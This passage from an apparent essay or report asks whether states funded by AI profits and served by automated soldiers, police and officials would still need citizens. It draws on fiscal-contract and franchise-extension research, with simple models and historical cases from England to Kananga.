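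A company that pays a tenth of all taxes will get a meeting with the finance minister if it threatens to leave the country. An ordinary taxpayer, such as a nurse, doesn't have that influence because one person's threat to leave has no effect on the budget. Dorrell thinks a government that shared out big technology companies' profits could stay democratic, but would be more likely to serve a narrower set of corporate interests. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI has concentrated capital and business investment, which gives the technology industry a stronger interest in capturing its regulators.

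A government can claim part of the profits by becoming an owner. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China. These arrangements make AI income a little more like oil income, because the state gets its share without taxing anyone's wages. But a 10% shareholder cannot order a company to pay dividends, and a government that profits from a company's sales has a reason to be lenient with it.

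Companies depend on governments too. The AI developer Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one in September 2026 (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). A court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. An AI company can therefore try to set conditions on how a state uses force, but the state can punish it, though in this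 case judges still decided how far the punishment could go.

### Soldiers

No army is close to doing without soldiers. To do so, a state would need machines that could fight, guard prisoners and patrol streets, other machines to repair and supply them, and a command system that a handful of people could run.

Ukraine has used drones on an enormous scale against Russia, but it still relies on a lot of human work. In December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with drones and ground robots that people steered from a distance, and sent no infantry. Earlier that year Ukraine had lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers. The robots took some people out of the line of fire, but the state still needed others to operate and repair the machines and to hold the ground.

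As Holmes argues about partial independence, a ruler could gain considerable freedom without replacing every soldier. Suppose 1,000 technicians with autonomous weapons could do the work of 100,000 soldiers. For the same payroll, the ruler could pay each technician a hundred times as much and choose them for loyalty. A draft that takes in every region and class does not allow such careful selection. But a few dozen technicians acting together might be able to disable the whole force. Even if the state needs them, so small a group might never refuse an order.

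Controlling a population also takes less capable machines than winning a war, because unarmed crowds have no artillery or jamming equipment. A state could therefore stop needing most of its police well before it could do without human soldiers. That order matters for democratic checks because governments usually send police to break up protests.

### Officials

A state needs fewer officials if it has fewer people to tax. The United States collects much of its income tax through employers, who withhold it from workers' pay. A government that got its revenue from a few large AI companies would need only a small office of skilled accountants to collect it, even if it automated nothing. Oil states have long needed fewer tax officials for the same reason.

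The rest of the work is harder to hand over to AI. The US government's dependence on its staff showed in October 2025, when Congress failed to renew its funding. Many agencies stopped supplying data, and CBO had to estimate September's accounts without some of it. Its estimate of spending was $25 billion too high. To be fully independent of its officials, a state would need offices that kept issuing payments, inspecting buildings and answering appeals when the staff stayed home.

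Governments have begun to let AI make decisions that the law used to reserve for trained people. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 afterward, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A tax or benefits office could likewise start by using AI for its simplest claims and check fewer of them each year.

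How far AI could replace a state's workers depends on how well it handles difficult cases. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Public offices face an added problem because people can appeal wrong decisions. If a system decided 98% of claims correctly, an office with a million claims a year would still make 20,000 mistakes, and someone would have to hear the resulting appeals. A government that abolished the right to appeal could automate sooner, so the number of officials a state needs depends partly on how well it intends to treat people.

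### Permission to build

Data centers have given ordinary residents a new kind of leverage, which comes from living where somebody wants to build rather than from working or paying taxes. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire (2026) in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

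This leverage has limits even if no government resorts to the forced purchases and emergency powers that Holmes describes. A company that loses a vote in one town can try the next one, or another country. American towns also get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can take decisions about data centers away from them. Congress can take such decisions away from the states. In 2005 it gave a federal regulator exclusive authority over where companies could build terminals for liquefied natural gas, although states kept some environmental powers. It could pass a similar law for data centers and justify it on national security grounds.

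Unlike a bus drivers' strike, which stops the buses even when it is illegal, a vote against a data center stops construction only if officials count the votes and judges enforce the result. The residents' leverage therefore depends on democratic checks and cannot be what keeps them in place. Blocking new data centers can delay the day when a state could run on AI alone, but it does not affect the ones that already exist.

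### How much work AI has replaced

Employers still need most of their workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no such loss across the workforce as a whole. Axios (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that the United States had lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers behind those figures think AI is a possible cause, and say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

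That pattern fits Myerson's expectation that office workers would lose their usefulness first. It has barely affected public revenue so far, since American income and payroll tax collections were still rising in the first eight months of fiscal 2026. No one can say with confidence which workers come next. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* compares current models of which jobs are vulnerable and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

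Some workers have used their leverage to slow its loss. Dorrell gives the example of American dockworkers, who went on strike and demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Both groups bargained while their employers still needed them. The young people whom companies never hired could not strike.

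## Whether paying taxes is what gives citizens a say

Taxpayers can sometimes gain leverage over a government by withholding money, as strikers do over an employer by withholding work. Many historians and economists think European parliaments won their powers this way. In a *fiscal contract*, a ruler grants representation in exchange for taxes he could not otherwise collect cheaply. If democratic checks still depend on that exchange, a government living on AI profits would have less reason to keep granting representation.

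Writers on the fiscal contract often combine the claim that paying taxes makes citizens more demanding with the claim that needing taxes makes rulers give way. Either claim could be true without the other. Citizens could demand more and get nothing, and a ruler could give way to a few rich taxpayers while everyone else stayed quiet.

### How the bargain works

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, consider a government that wants revenue from citizens who own taxable assets. Merchants can avoid tax by shipping their silver abroad, keeping false books or trading less, while landowners cannot move their fields. To make merchants more willing to pay, the government may adopt policies they prefer, such as staying out of a war that would close their trade routes. Bates and Lien argue that citizens may get better terms the more easily they can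 move their assets.

In a simplified version of their model, *t* is the tax rate, *B*₀ is the wealth the ruler can reach if he ignores its owners' wishes, and *B*₁ is the larger amount he can reach if he defers to them. Deferring costs him *c*, and λ measures how much he values one more unit of revenue. He gives way if

λ*t*(*B*₁ − *B*₀) > *c*

Suppose merchants and landowners each own 100 units of wealth and the tax rate is 20%. If the ruler ignores the merchants, they hide half their wealth and he collects 10. If he consults them, they hide only a tenth and he collects 18. If λ is 1, consulting them is worth up to 8 units to him. The landowners pay 20 whatever he does, so he has no fiscal reason to consult them.

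Bates and Lien take the need for revenue as given, which amounts to holding λ fixed, but AI could lower λ. If AI profits filled the treasury and λ fell to a quarter, consulting the merchants would be worth only 2 units.

The model also predicts which citizens get a say. Bates and Lien say it explains democracy's limits as well as its origins, because particular groups of owners can gain control over policy. Most wage earners can't easily hide their income, while AI companies can move profits abroad, so a state that taxed both would have more reason to bargain with the companies.

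The political scientist Margaret Levi made a related argument in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She assumes that rulers take as much revenue as they can, given their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and how much they care about the future. Chasing every taxpayer would be too expensive, so rulers rely on what Levi calls *quasi-voluntary compliance*. Most people pay because they expect the ruler to keep his promises and their neighbors to pay too, and the state punishes those it catches cheating. A parliament gives taxpayers a place to bargain with the ruler over taxes and check that he keeps his promises.

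Cheaper tax enforcement would reduce taxpayers' bargaining power even if the state needed their money just as much. If AI could trace every payment and asset, the merchants in the example could hide almost nothing, so *B*₀ would rise toward *B*₁ and the ruler would gain little by consulting them.

### England before and after 1688

The standard example of a fiscal contract is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange and his wife Mary replaced James II. North and Weingast (1989) begin their account in *Constitutions and Commitment* with the Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603 and were always short of money.

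People expected the king to pay for government from his own income, which came from Crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues. In 1617 this income was £450,000, but the Crown spent £486,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown lands. James I sold another quarter and Charles I sold the rest, and each sale reduced the next year's income. Parliament could vote new taxes, but it wanted limits on royal power in return, and the kings often dissolved it without a deal.

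The Crown looked for money elsewhere. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown also sold monopolies over established trades, such as soap making, and demanded loans under threat. In 1617 James borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and repaid nothing until 1628. Judges offered little protection, because the king could and did dismiss them.

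In the 1630s, new customs duties almost made the Crown solvent. Charles I governed for eleven years without calling a Parliament, until a war with the Scots cost more than he could raise. Civil war, his execution and a republic followed, but the Stuarts were back on the throne by 1660. They then tried to control Parliament from within by rewriting the charters of towns that elected its members. In the mid-1680s those towns returned 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition. James II might have kept this advantage if he had not turned on his own supporters.

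After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for any new tax, and Parliament limited the Crown's other sources of income. Parliament soon won the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. In exchange, Parliament voted King William enough money to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast call this arrangement self-enforcing. The king got more revenue by respecting it than his predecessors had by force, and he knew that Parliament's supporters had already removed two kings.

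The new arrangement also reassured lenders. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Its founders worried that few people would subscribe, but investors took up the whole loan in less than two weeks. Borrowing grew quickly, according to North and Weingast's figures.

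| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

The English government's debt rose from 2–3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. Lenders normally charge a higher rate to a borrower who owes that much more, but the rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in early 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government.

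### Other explanations for the English case

Later historians have questioned both the timing and the cause. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark examined returns on private land and loans between 1540 and 1800. If the Stuarts had made property unsafe, investors should have wanted higher returns before 1688 than after, but he found no such break. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, largely because of wars.

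David Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) attributes much of the change to party politics. The government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs were in power, and many of its creditors were Whigs. In this account, Parliament's veto protected lenders only while their allies controlled Parliament. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) emphasizes the large professional service that collected the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, and lenders may have trusted these tax collectors as much as the constitution.

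North and Weingast concede that lenders had been willing to deal with kings, since the later Stuarts borrowed over a million pounds before Charles II suspended payments in 1672. They also find it plausible that older property rights and the common law would eventually have restrained the Crown anyway. But they argue that debt rose too far and too fast after 1688 for economic growth alone to explain it.

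The kings also lacked reliable armies, as well as money. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army. James II did have one in 1688, but several of his leading officers deserted to William, who had landed with a Dutch force. England is therefore weak evidence that control of taxes is enough to restrain a ruler. It is also an example of wealthy people winning power for themselves, since Parliament represented property owners and few English people could vote.

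### Taxes without a bargain

In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues that royal power came first, contrary to the usual account. Medieval English kings were strong enough to tax their most powerful nobles and compel them to attend Parliament. Attendance began as a duty, and Parliament became a lasting institution because these nobles had to be there. French kings had less power over their nobles, and their assemblies met irregularly and achieved less.

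If Boucoyannis is right that representation did not come from rulers' weakness, the loss of ordinary workers' taxes might matter less than Drago and Laine fear. A government would instead need enough power over the owners of AI to make them pay taxes and obey the same laws as everyone else. That power would also be hard to get, and the cash-strapped government Carvalho imagines would not have it.

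Governments have also introduced major taxes without sharing power widely. Mares and Queralt (2015), in *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation*, found that countries with restricted voting rights often adopted the income tax early. Landowners who controlled such governments could use the tax to shift the burden onto industrialists. Japan introduced an income tax in 1887, three years before its first parliamentary election. Prussia, which reformed its income tax in 1891, did tie representation to taxes, but its voting system gave the votes of the largest taxpayers far more weight than those of the poor.

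These cases show that taxation does not guarantee democracy, but the argument about AI depends only on the claim that democracy cannot last without taxation. Michael Herb's *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005) is more relevant because it compares countries by the share of government revenue that came from rents. Rents also make countries richer, which may help democracy. After allowing for this, Herb found no consistent evidence that relying on rents made countries less democratic overall. Scholars of oil states still dispute that result.

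Michael Ross tested the effect of taxes themselves in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Higher taxes tended to make a country more democratic when measured relative to what the government provided, but not when measured as a share of income. People seem to object more to getting too little for their taxes than to paying a lot. A state that used AI profits to cut taxes and improve services would be offering an unusually good deal, so Ross's finding gives some reason to expect less pressure on it. But his data cannot show whether people who already had a vote would let a government take it away.

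### Whether taxes make citizens more demanding

The best test of the claim about citizens comes from Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its provincial government lost control of a diamond-rich territory in 2015, and its revenue fell by 40%. The governor turned to the property tax, which the state had never tried to collect from most residents. The government thus began to need its citizens' money, which is roughly the reverse of what might happen with AI.

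For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel worked with the government to choose at random which neighborhoods its tax collectors would visit first in 2016. The collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. Across the 356 neighborhoods compared, 11.6% of owners paid where collectors had visited and 0.1% paid elsewhere.

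He then observed who attended town hall meetings about public spending or left an evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighborhoods, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost people about a day's household income on average, counting travel and lost time. The effect was still present an average of eight months after collection.

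Weigel considers three explanations. The first is that people who paid felt entitled to something for their money, but they participated no more than people who didn't pay. The second is that the visits persuaded residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so worth lobbying. Some evidence supports this, since the effect was larger in neighborhoods that had seen less of the state before. Weigel thinks the third explanation, bargaining, fits best. Many people who had registered but not paid came to the meetings and demanded better services before they would pay. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

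This is close to what Bates and Lien would predict, but most residents were dealing with a tax collector for the first time. The ICTD, a research center on taxation and development, notes that the effect might fade as people get used to paying taxes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Americans or Germans who have paid income tax all their working lives. The ICTD also notes that 75% of those who attended the town halls were men.

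In an experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler used public awareness campaigns to vary how far people thought taxes paid for local government. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, she found that people are more motivated to monitor and punish a government when they pay taxes. Other researchers reran her analysis in 2022 with her data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. This makes a calculation error less likely, but nobody repeated the experiment with new people.

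In Uganda, researchers asked people for the smallest share of a group fund they would accept from its leader. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* reports that people who had paid a simulated tax set this minimum 13% higher on average. Among adult men who earned wages, the increase was 30%. Observers who had lost nothing themselves were no more likely to punish the leader when the citizen he dealt with had been taxed. The researchers concluded that taxed people were reacting to their own loss, not applying a stricter standard of fairness.

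A larger project in Ghana and Uganda found little evidence that taxes made people demand more accountability. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments in the two countries to see whether people would do more to monitor spending when the money came from taxes than when it came from oil or aid (*On Revenues and Accountability*, 2018; published as *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, 2019). Hearing that a budget contains tax money may affect people less than having a tax collector come to their door.

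The source of the money may also matter less than whether people think of it as theirs. In further experiments in the same countries, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that people demanded more when they felt that public money belonged to them. Their paper, *Owning It*, applies this idea to oil and aid as well as taxes. Citizens who regarded AI profits as common property might watch them as closely as they watch their taxes.

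De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that value-added tax may create much less public pressure than taxes people pay directly, because shops include it in their prices and people barely notice it. If they are right, established democracies have long raised much of their money through consumption taxes that do little to make citizens more demanding.

Together, the experiments support a limited version of the claim about citizens. When a state starts collecting a visible tax, people can begin to demand more from it, at least for some months and in places where the state had done little before. Just telling people where public money comes from has had mixed results.

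### Whether needing taxes makes rulers concede

Fewer studies have tested what governments do in response. Weigel measured what residents did and believed, but not whether the government gave them anything. Kananga's residents became more demanding during a period when the authorities cancelled national elections twice, in 2016 and 2017.

Brazil provides better evidence on spending. In *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, Gadenne (2016) studied a program that helped municipalities modernize their tax offices. Towns decided when to apply, but the program's limited capacity determined when they could start, so she could compare towns that began at different times. After five years, each real invested was bringing in about one extra real of tax a year. The towns' stock of classrooms grew by 4–5%, and the quality of school facilities improved slightly.

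Gadenne compared this with extra money from the federal government, which rises when a town's population crosses any of 14 thresholds. Mayors could spend these transfers as freely as local taxes. An equal increase in transfers had no effect on school buildings. Neither kind of money improved health facilities. Most towns in the study received only one kind of extra money, but she found the same results in the small group that received both.

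*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) used the same population thresholds to study politicians. Larger transfers led to more observed corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. They also made sitting mayors more likely to win reelection, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*. Gadenne found signs that extra tax revenue did not increase corruption.

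However, Litschig and Morrison, whom Gadenne cites, found that the same federal transfers improved education in the 1980s. Gadenne's own results also suggest an explanation other than bargaining. The gap between the effects of taxes and transfers was smaller in towns with a local radio station, perhaps because listeners knew how much money the mayor had received. If so, publishing an accurate account of AI revenue might preserve some of the discipline that taxes provide, but only where voters could still remove officials who misspent the money.

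Politicians may not see much difference between kinds of revenue. In an experiment on more than 500 members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda, de la Cuesta and colleagues found little sign that the members distinguished between taxes, oil and aid. If politicians do not expect taxpayers to be harder to satisfy, the need for taxes gives them little reason to offer taxpayers more.

Rulers also gain less from a concession if it does not persuade people to pay. In Sierra Leone, researchers gave citizens a say over local budgets through online town halls joined by phone. Tax compliance rose only among supporters of the governing party, according to the International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*. In the earlier formula, *B*₁ exceeded *B*₀ only for those supporters. A ruler who cared only about revenue would have had no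 reason to consult the government's opponents, the group democratic checks most need to protect.

The claim about rulers therefore has some support as it applies to spending by elected local governments. The modern experiments do not show that needing taxes makes a government grant new political rights. The evidence for that is mainly historical, and England is the strongest case.

### Whether rights lapse when the need for taxes ends

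None of these studies tested what happens when a state stops taxing people who already have political rights. Some older cases come closer. North and Weingast note that medieval rulers tended to repudiate their debts when a second, larger source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of his country's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy religious order, in similar circumstances. Charles I stopped calling Parliament when other revenue nearly covered his costs.

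These cases fit the worry about AI, but the victims had weak protection. The Jews and the Templars had no institution that could block the king. In the 1630s Parliament met only when the king called it, so Charles could escape its check by not calling it. A modern government that wanted to end elections would have to act openly against the laws that require them and the judges and officials who expect them to take place.

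The simplified model can include this difference. Let *r* be what it would cost a government to abolish a right that citizens already have. The government keeps the right as long as

λ*t*(*B*₁ − *B*₀) + *r* > *c*

Suppose deferring to the merchants costs the ruler 5 units. When their cooperation is worth 8, he grants them a say. After AI income reduces its value to 2, he would no longer grant it. But if abolishing it would cost him 4 units in resistance and disorder (*r*), he keeps it, because the 2 units of cooperation and the 4 units of avoided disorder together exceed the 5 units that deferring costs him. Rights can therefore outlast the need that produced them, provided that *r* does not depend on the same need. If people resist by refusing to pay taxes, *r* shrinks along with λ.

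Democracies have already stopped making the right to vote depend on paying taxes. Many American states once limited voting to people who owned property or paid taxes. In 1964 the Twenty-fourth Amendment banned any tax requirement for voting in federal elections, and citizens who owe no income tax now vote on the same terms as everyone else. The fiscal contract cannot explain why these individuals keep their vote. It might still help explain why elections survive, since governments have continued to need taxpayers as a group.

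Brazil shows how a check might weaken without disappearing. Towns with larger transfers still held elections, but their mayors became harder to defeat even as corruption rose. Mayors cannot abolish local elections because national law requires them, but a national government with a large independent income would have no higher level of government to stop it from abolishing elections.

Parliament responded to this danger after 1688 by keeping the Crown short of money it could spend on its own. In 1690 it granted William and Mary most of the customs revenue for only four years, so they would have to come back for more. A modern legislature could treat AI income the same way. The US Constitution already forbids spending without an act of Congress, whether the money comes from taxes on wages or from a stake in an AI company. But William could not spend taxes that Parliament had never raised,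 whereas AI income would already be in the Treasury, and a president could spend it without Congress if officials were willing to release it.

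## Whether military service and work won the vote, and whether the vote still rests on them

Most people got the vote long after parliaments had won control of taxes. About 3% of Britain's population could vote after the reform of 1832, and women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928. People who owned little and paid little tax still had leverage because they could stop working, fight badly or revolt. If that leverage won them the vote and still protects it, machines that work and fight could put the vote at risk.

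### Why rulers facing a revolt might share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich rulers let poor people vote to solve a commitment problem, even though they expected a poor majority to tax them. When a crowd threatens revolution, the rulers can offer it money, but they can stop paying once the crowd goes home. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes future payments believable.

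Suppose a country has 80 poor people who each earn 10 a year and 20 rich people who each earn 90. In a democracy the poor would tax all income at 50% and share the proceeds equally, which would leave each poor person with 18. (Acemoglu and Robinson assume that beyond some rate the rich would move their assets out of reach of the tax.) A revolution would destroy 57% of the economy and leave each poor person with 14. The poor would therefore prefer the vote to a revolution, and a revolution to still earning 10.

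The rulers can also pay the poor 18 this year and keep power. Whether that is enough depends on *q*, the chance that a revolt will be possible in any later year. Let *N* be a poor person's income without redistribution, *D* the income in a democracy, *R* the income after a revolution, and δ the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The rulers have to extend the vote when

*D* − δ(1 − *q*)(*D* − *N*) < *R* < *D*

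The expression on the left is the value of temporary payments to a poor person, as a steady yearly income. If δ is 0.9 and a revolt is possible one year in twenty, it comes to 11.2, which is less than 14, so the poor would revolt unless they got the vote. If a revolt were possible four years in five, the payments would be worth 16.6 and the rulers could keep power by paying. The payments are just enough to prevent a revolt when one is possible four years in nine.

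That line is only approximate, because people who expected to get the vote at the next crisis might accept money in this one. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to their model. In this example, if crises came one year in twenty, taking the money now and the vote at the next crisis would be worth 13.3 to the poor, so they would still revolt.

Oddly, the model implies that a constant threat of revolt makes the vote less likely, because rulers who always face that threat can be trusted to keep redistributing income. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but conceded real parliamentary rule only in 1919. Workers in Britain and France were less organized and got an effective vote sooner.

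The British evidence in *Why did the west extend the franchise?* includes the riots that preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and a statement by the prime minister, Earl Grey, that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the west extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misreads Grey and makes errors in presenting the evidence. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938, and found robust evidence consistent with the theory that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) covers the whole world and also finds that poorer classes forced governments to give them the vote, although women seem to have gained it because parties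 were looking for votes.

Work helped win the vote most directly when people withheld it. In April 1893, Belgian workers began a general strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Within a week, parliament agreed to let all men vote, but it gave extra votes to men with property or education. A second general strike in 1902 won nothing, and Belgian men got equal votes only after the First World War.

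In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, though, poor people win the vote because they can seize the economy, whatever their work is worth to the rulers. Automated policing would therefore matter more than automated factories. If automated policing reduced the value of a revolution to the poor from 14 to 11, temporary payments worth 11.2 would be enough to prevent one, and the rulers could keep power even though revolts were rare. If it reduced that value below 10, the rulers would not have to pay anything.

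This applies to people who do not yet have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rulers cannot withdraw the vote once they have granted it, which makes *r*, the cost of abolishing a right in the earlier inequality for taxpayers' rights, infinite. They argue that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. But France is an exception in the history they recount. It gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic in 1851.

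### Armies that needed everyone

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) applies similar reasoning to soldiers. Conscripts win wars only if they try hard, and officers cannot watch all of them. Rulers can promise to reward them after victory, but peace removes the reason to keep that promise, whereas giving conscripts the vote makes the reward permanent.

Ticchi and Vindigni expect rulers to grant the vote in exchange for military service only when the danger from abroad is moderate. If defeat would cost the rulers little, they concede nothing. If defeat would ruin them, they can credibly promise soldiers money instead, because soldiers they cheated after one war would not fight in the next. When the danger is moderate, soldiers would not believe that promise, so rulers have to grant the vote. The argument applies to mass conscript armies, not professional forces.

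The timing of many reforms fits the idea that military service and work won the vote. Britain mobilized 6.2 million men in the First World War, 13% of its population, and its electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million in 1918. In 1917 the Kaiser promised Prussians equal votes once the war was over. President Wilson told the US Senate in 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war.

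Other cases fit poorly with the theory that military service won the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni list Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries that adopted universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919, but all four were neutral in the First World War. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Britain's three nineteenth-century voting reforms also came without a major war, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite explain those reforms better. They attribute Germany's choice of welfare over democracy to its exposed borders, while Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it to organized workers. Ticchi and Vindigni also rely largely on geography to judge how much danger a country faced, which makes it easy to fit the theory to outcomes they already know.

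A broader test gives the military account limited support. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) studied conscription and voting rights around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made states more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars, and it had no link to democratization more generally. This suggests that soldiers have leverage while a government needs them to fight and lose most of it when the fighting stops.

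States needed mass armies for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tracks army size in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railroads, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land or haul its food by wagon. After 1859, when France first made serious use of trains in a war, wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate missiles were becoming available, that share fell by about the same amount, though this estimate is less certain because there have been few great-power wars since. Army size across the thirteen powers did not clearly change after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army.

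Among great powers at war, democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms than other states did, after adjusting for wealth, population and other differences. Voters may be more willing to fight, or governments that needed many soldiers may have had to give them the vote, and these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

*Forged Through Fire* (Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, 2017) extends the argument back to ancient Athens. Medieval rulers relied on small numbers of armored horsemen and conceded little to peasants, but gunpowder required many infantrymen and forced elites to share some rights. Passages from the book quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017) place full democracy in a "Goldilocks zone" of countries with capable governments, where wars were terrible but survivable if everyone took part. But large armies have also served dictators. The Claremont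 Review of Books notes in its review that Nazi Germany and the communist powers raised theirs through fear, promises of economic benefits and national pride.

In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn argues that professional armies, automated warfare and the end of conscription are already making ordinary people less important to defending a country, and he worries that democracy may waste away unless some other great task requires them. According to the publisher's summary of the book, past democracies disappeared quickly once the powerful no longer needed citizens to defend them. Athens is a doubtful example, because Macedon ended its democracy in 322 BC by defeating the city and then restricting citizenship to men with enough property.

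### Why rulers who need workers may repress them

Anyone who needs workers has a reason to stop them from leaving, organizing or voting for higher wages. Slave owners, for example, depended on their slaves more completely than most employers have depended on their workers. The argument about AI, however, treats a state's need for its people as a protection for them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on force to make refusing a job more painful. Force is more profitable when a worker's effort is worth more. When workers become scarce, each worker's output sells for more, which makes force more attractive. But workers also have better alternatives, such as escaping to a town that will hire them, which makes force less effective. Scarcity increases coercion only if its direct effect on the price of output is larger than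 its effect on those alternatives.

Labor became scarce in Europe after 1347, when the Black Death killed somewhere between a third and half of the population. English landowners responded with laws in 1349 and 1351 that limited wages to their level before the plague and let officials jail people who refused work. Employers still competed for workers, wages rose, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually bound peasants to the land more tightly than before. The historian Robert Brenner argued in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) that the plague could not have decided the outcome, since it struck both regions. He thought it depended on how well peasants could organize against their lords.

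Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, compared areas within German-speaking central Europe. Where the plague killed more people, towns were more likely to adopt elections and land ownership became more equal. Centuries later, voters in those areas were more independent of landowners, and fewer of them supported the Nazis in 1930 and 1932. These results support the idea that workers gain leverage when they are scarce, and suggest that political habits can outlive the scarcity that produced them, since the population had recovered long before Germany held parliamentary elections.

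Landowners who needed many workers generally opposed democracy until late in the twentieth century. In *Landowners and Democracy* (2017), Albertus measured how heavily countries' farming had relied on large numbers of laborers since 1930. Greater reliance went with less stable democracy, a narrower vote and less free elections. This relationship began to reverse around the 1970s. Albertus suggests that landowners had come to fear dictators, who could seize their estates, more than voters.

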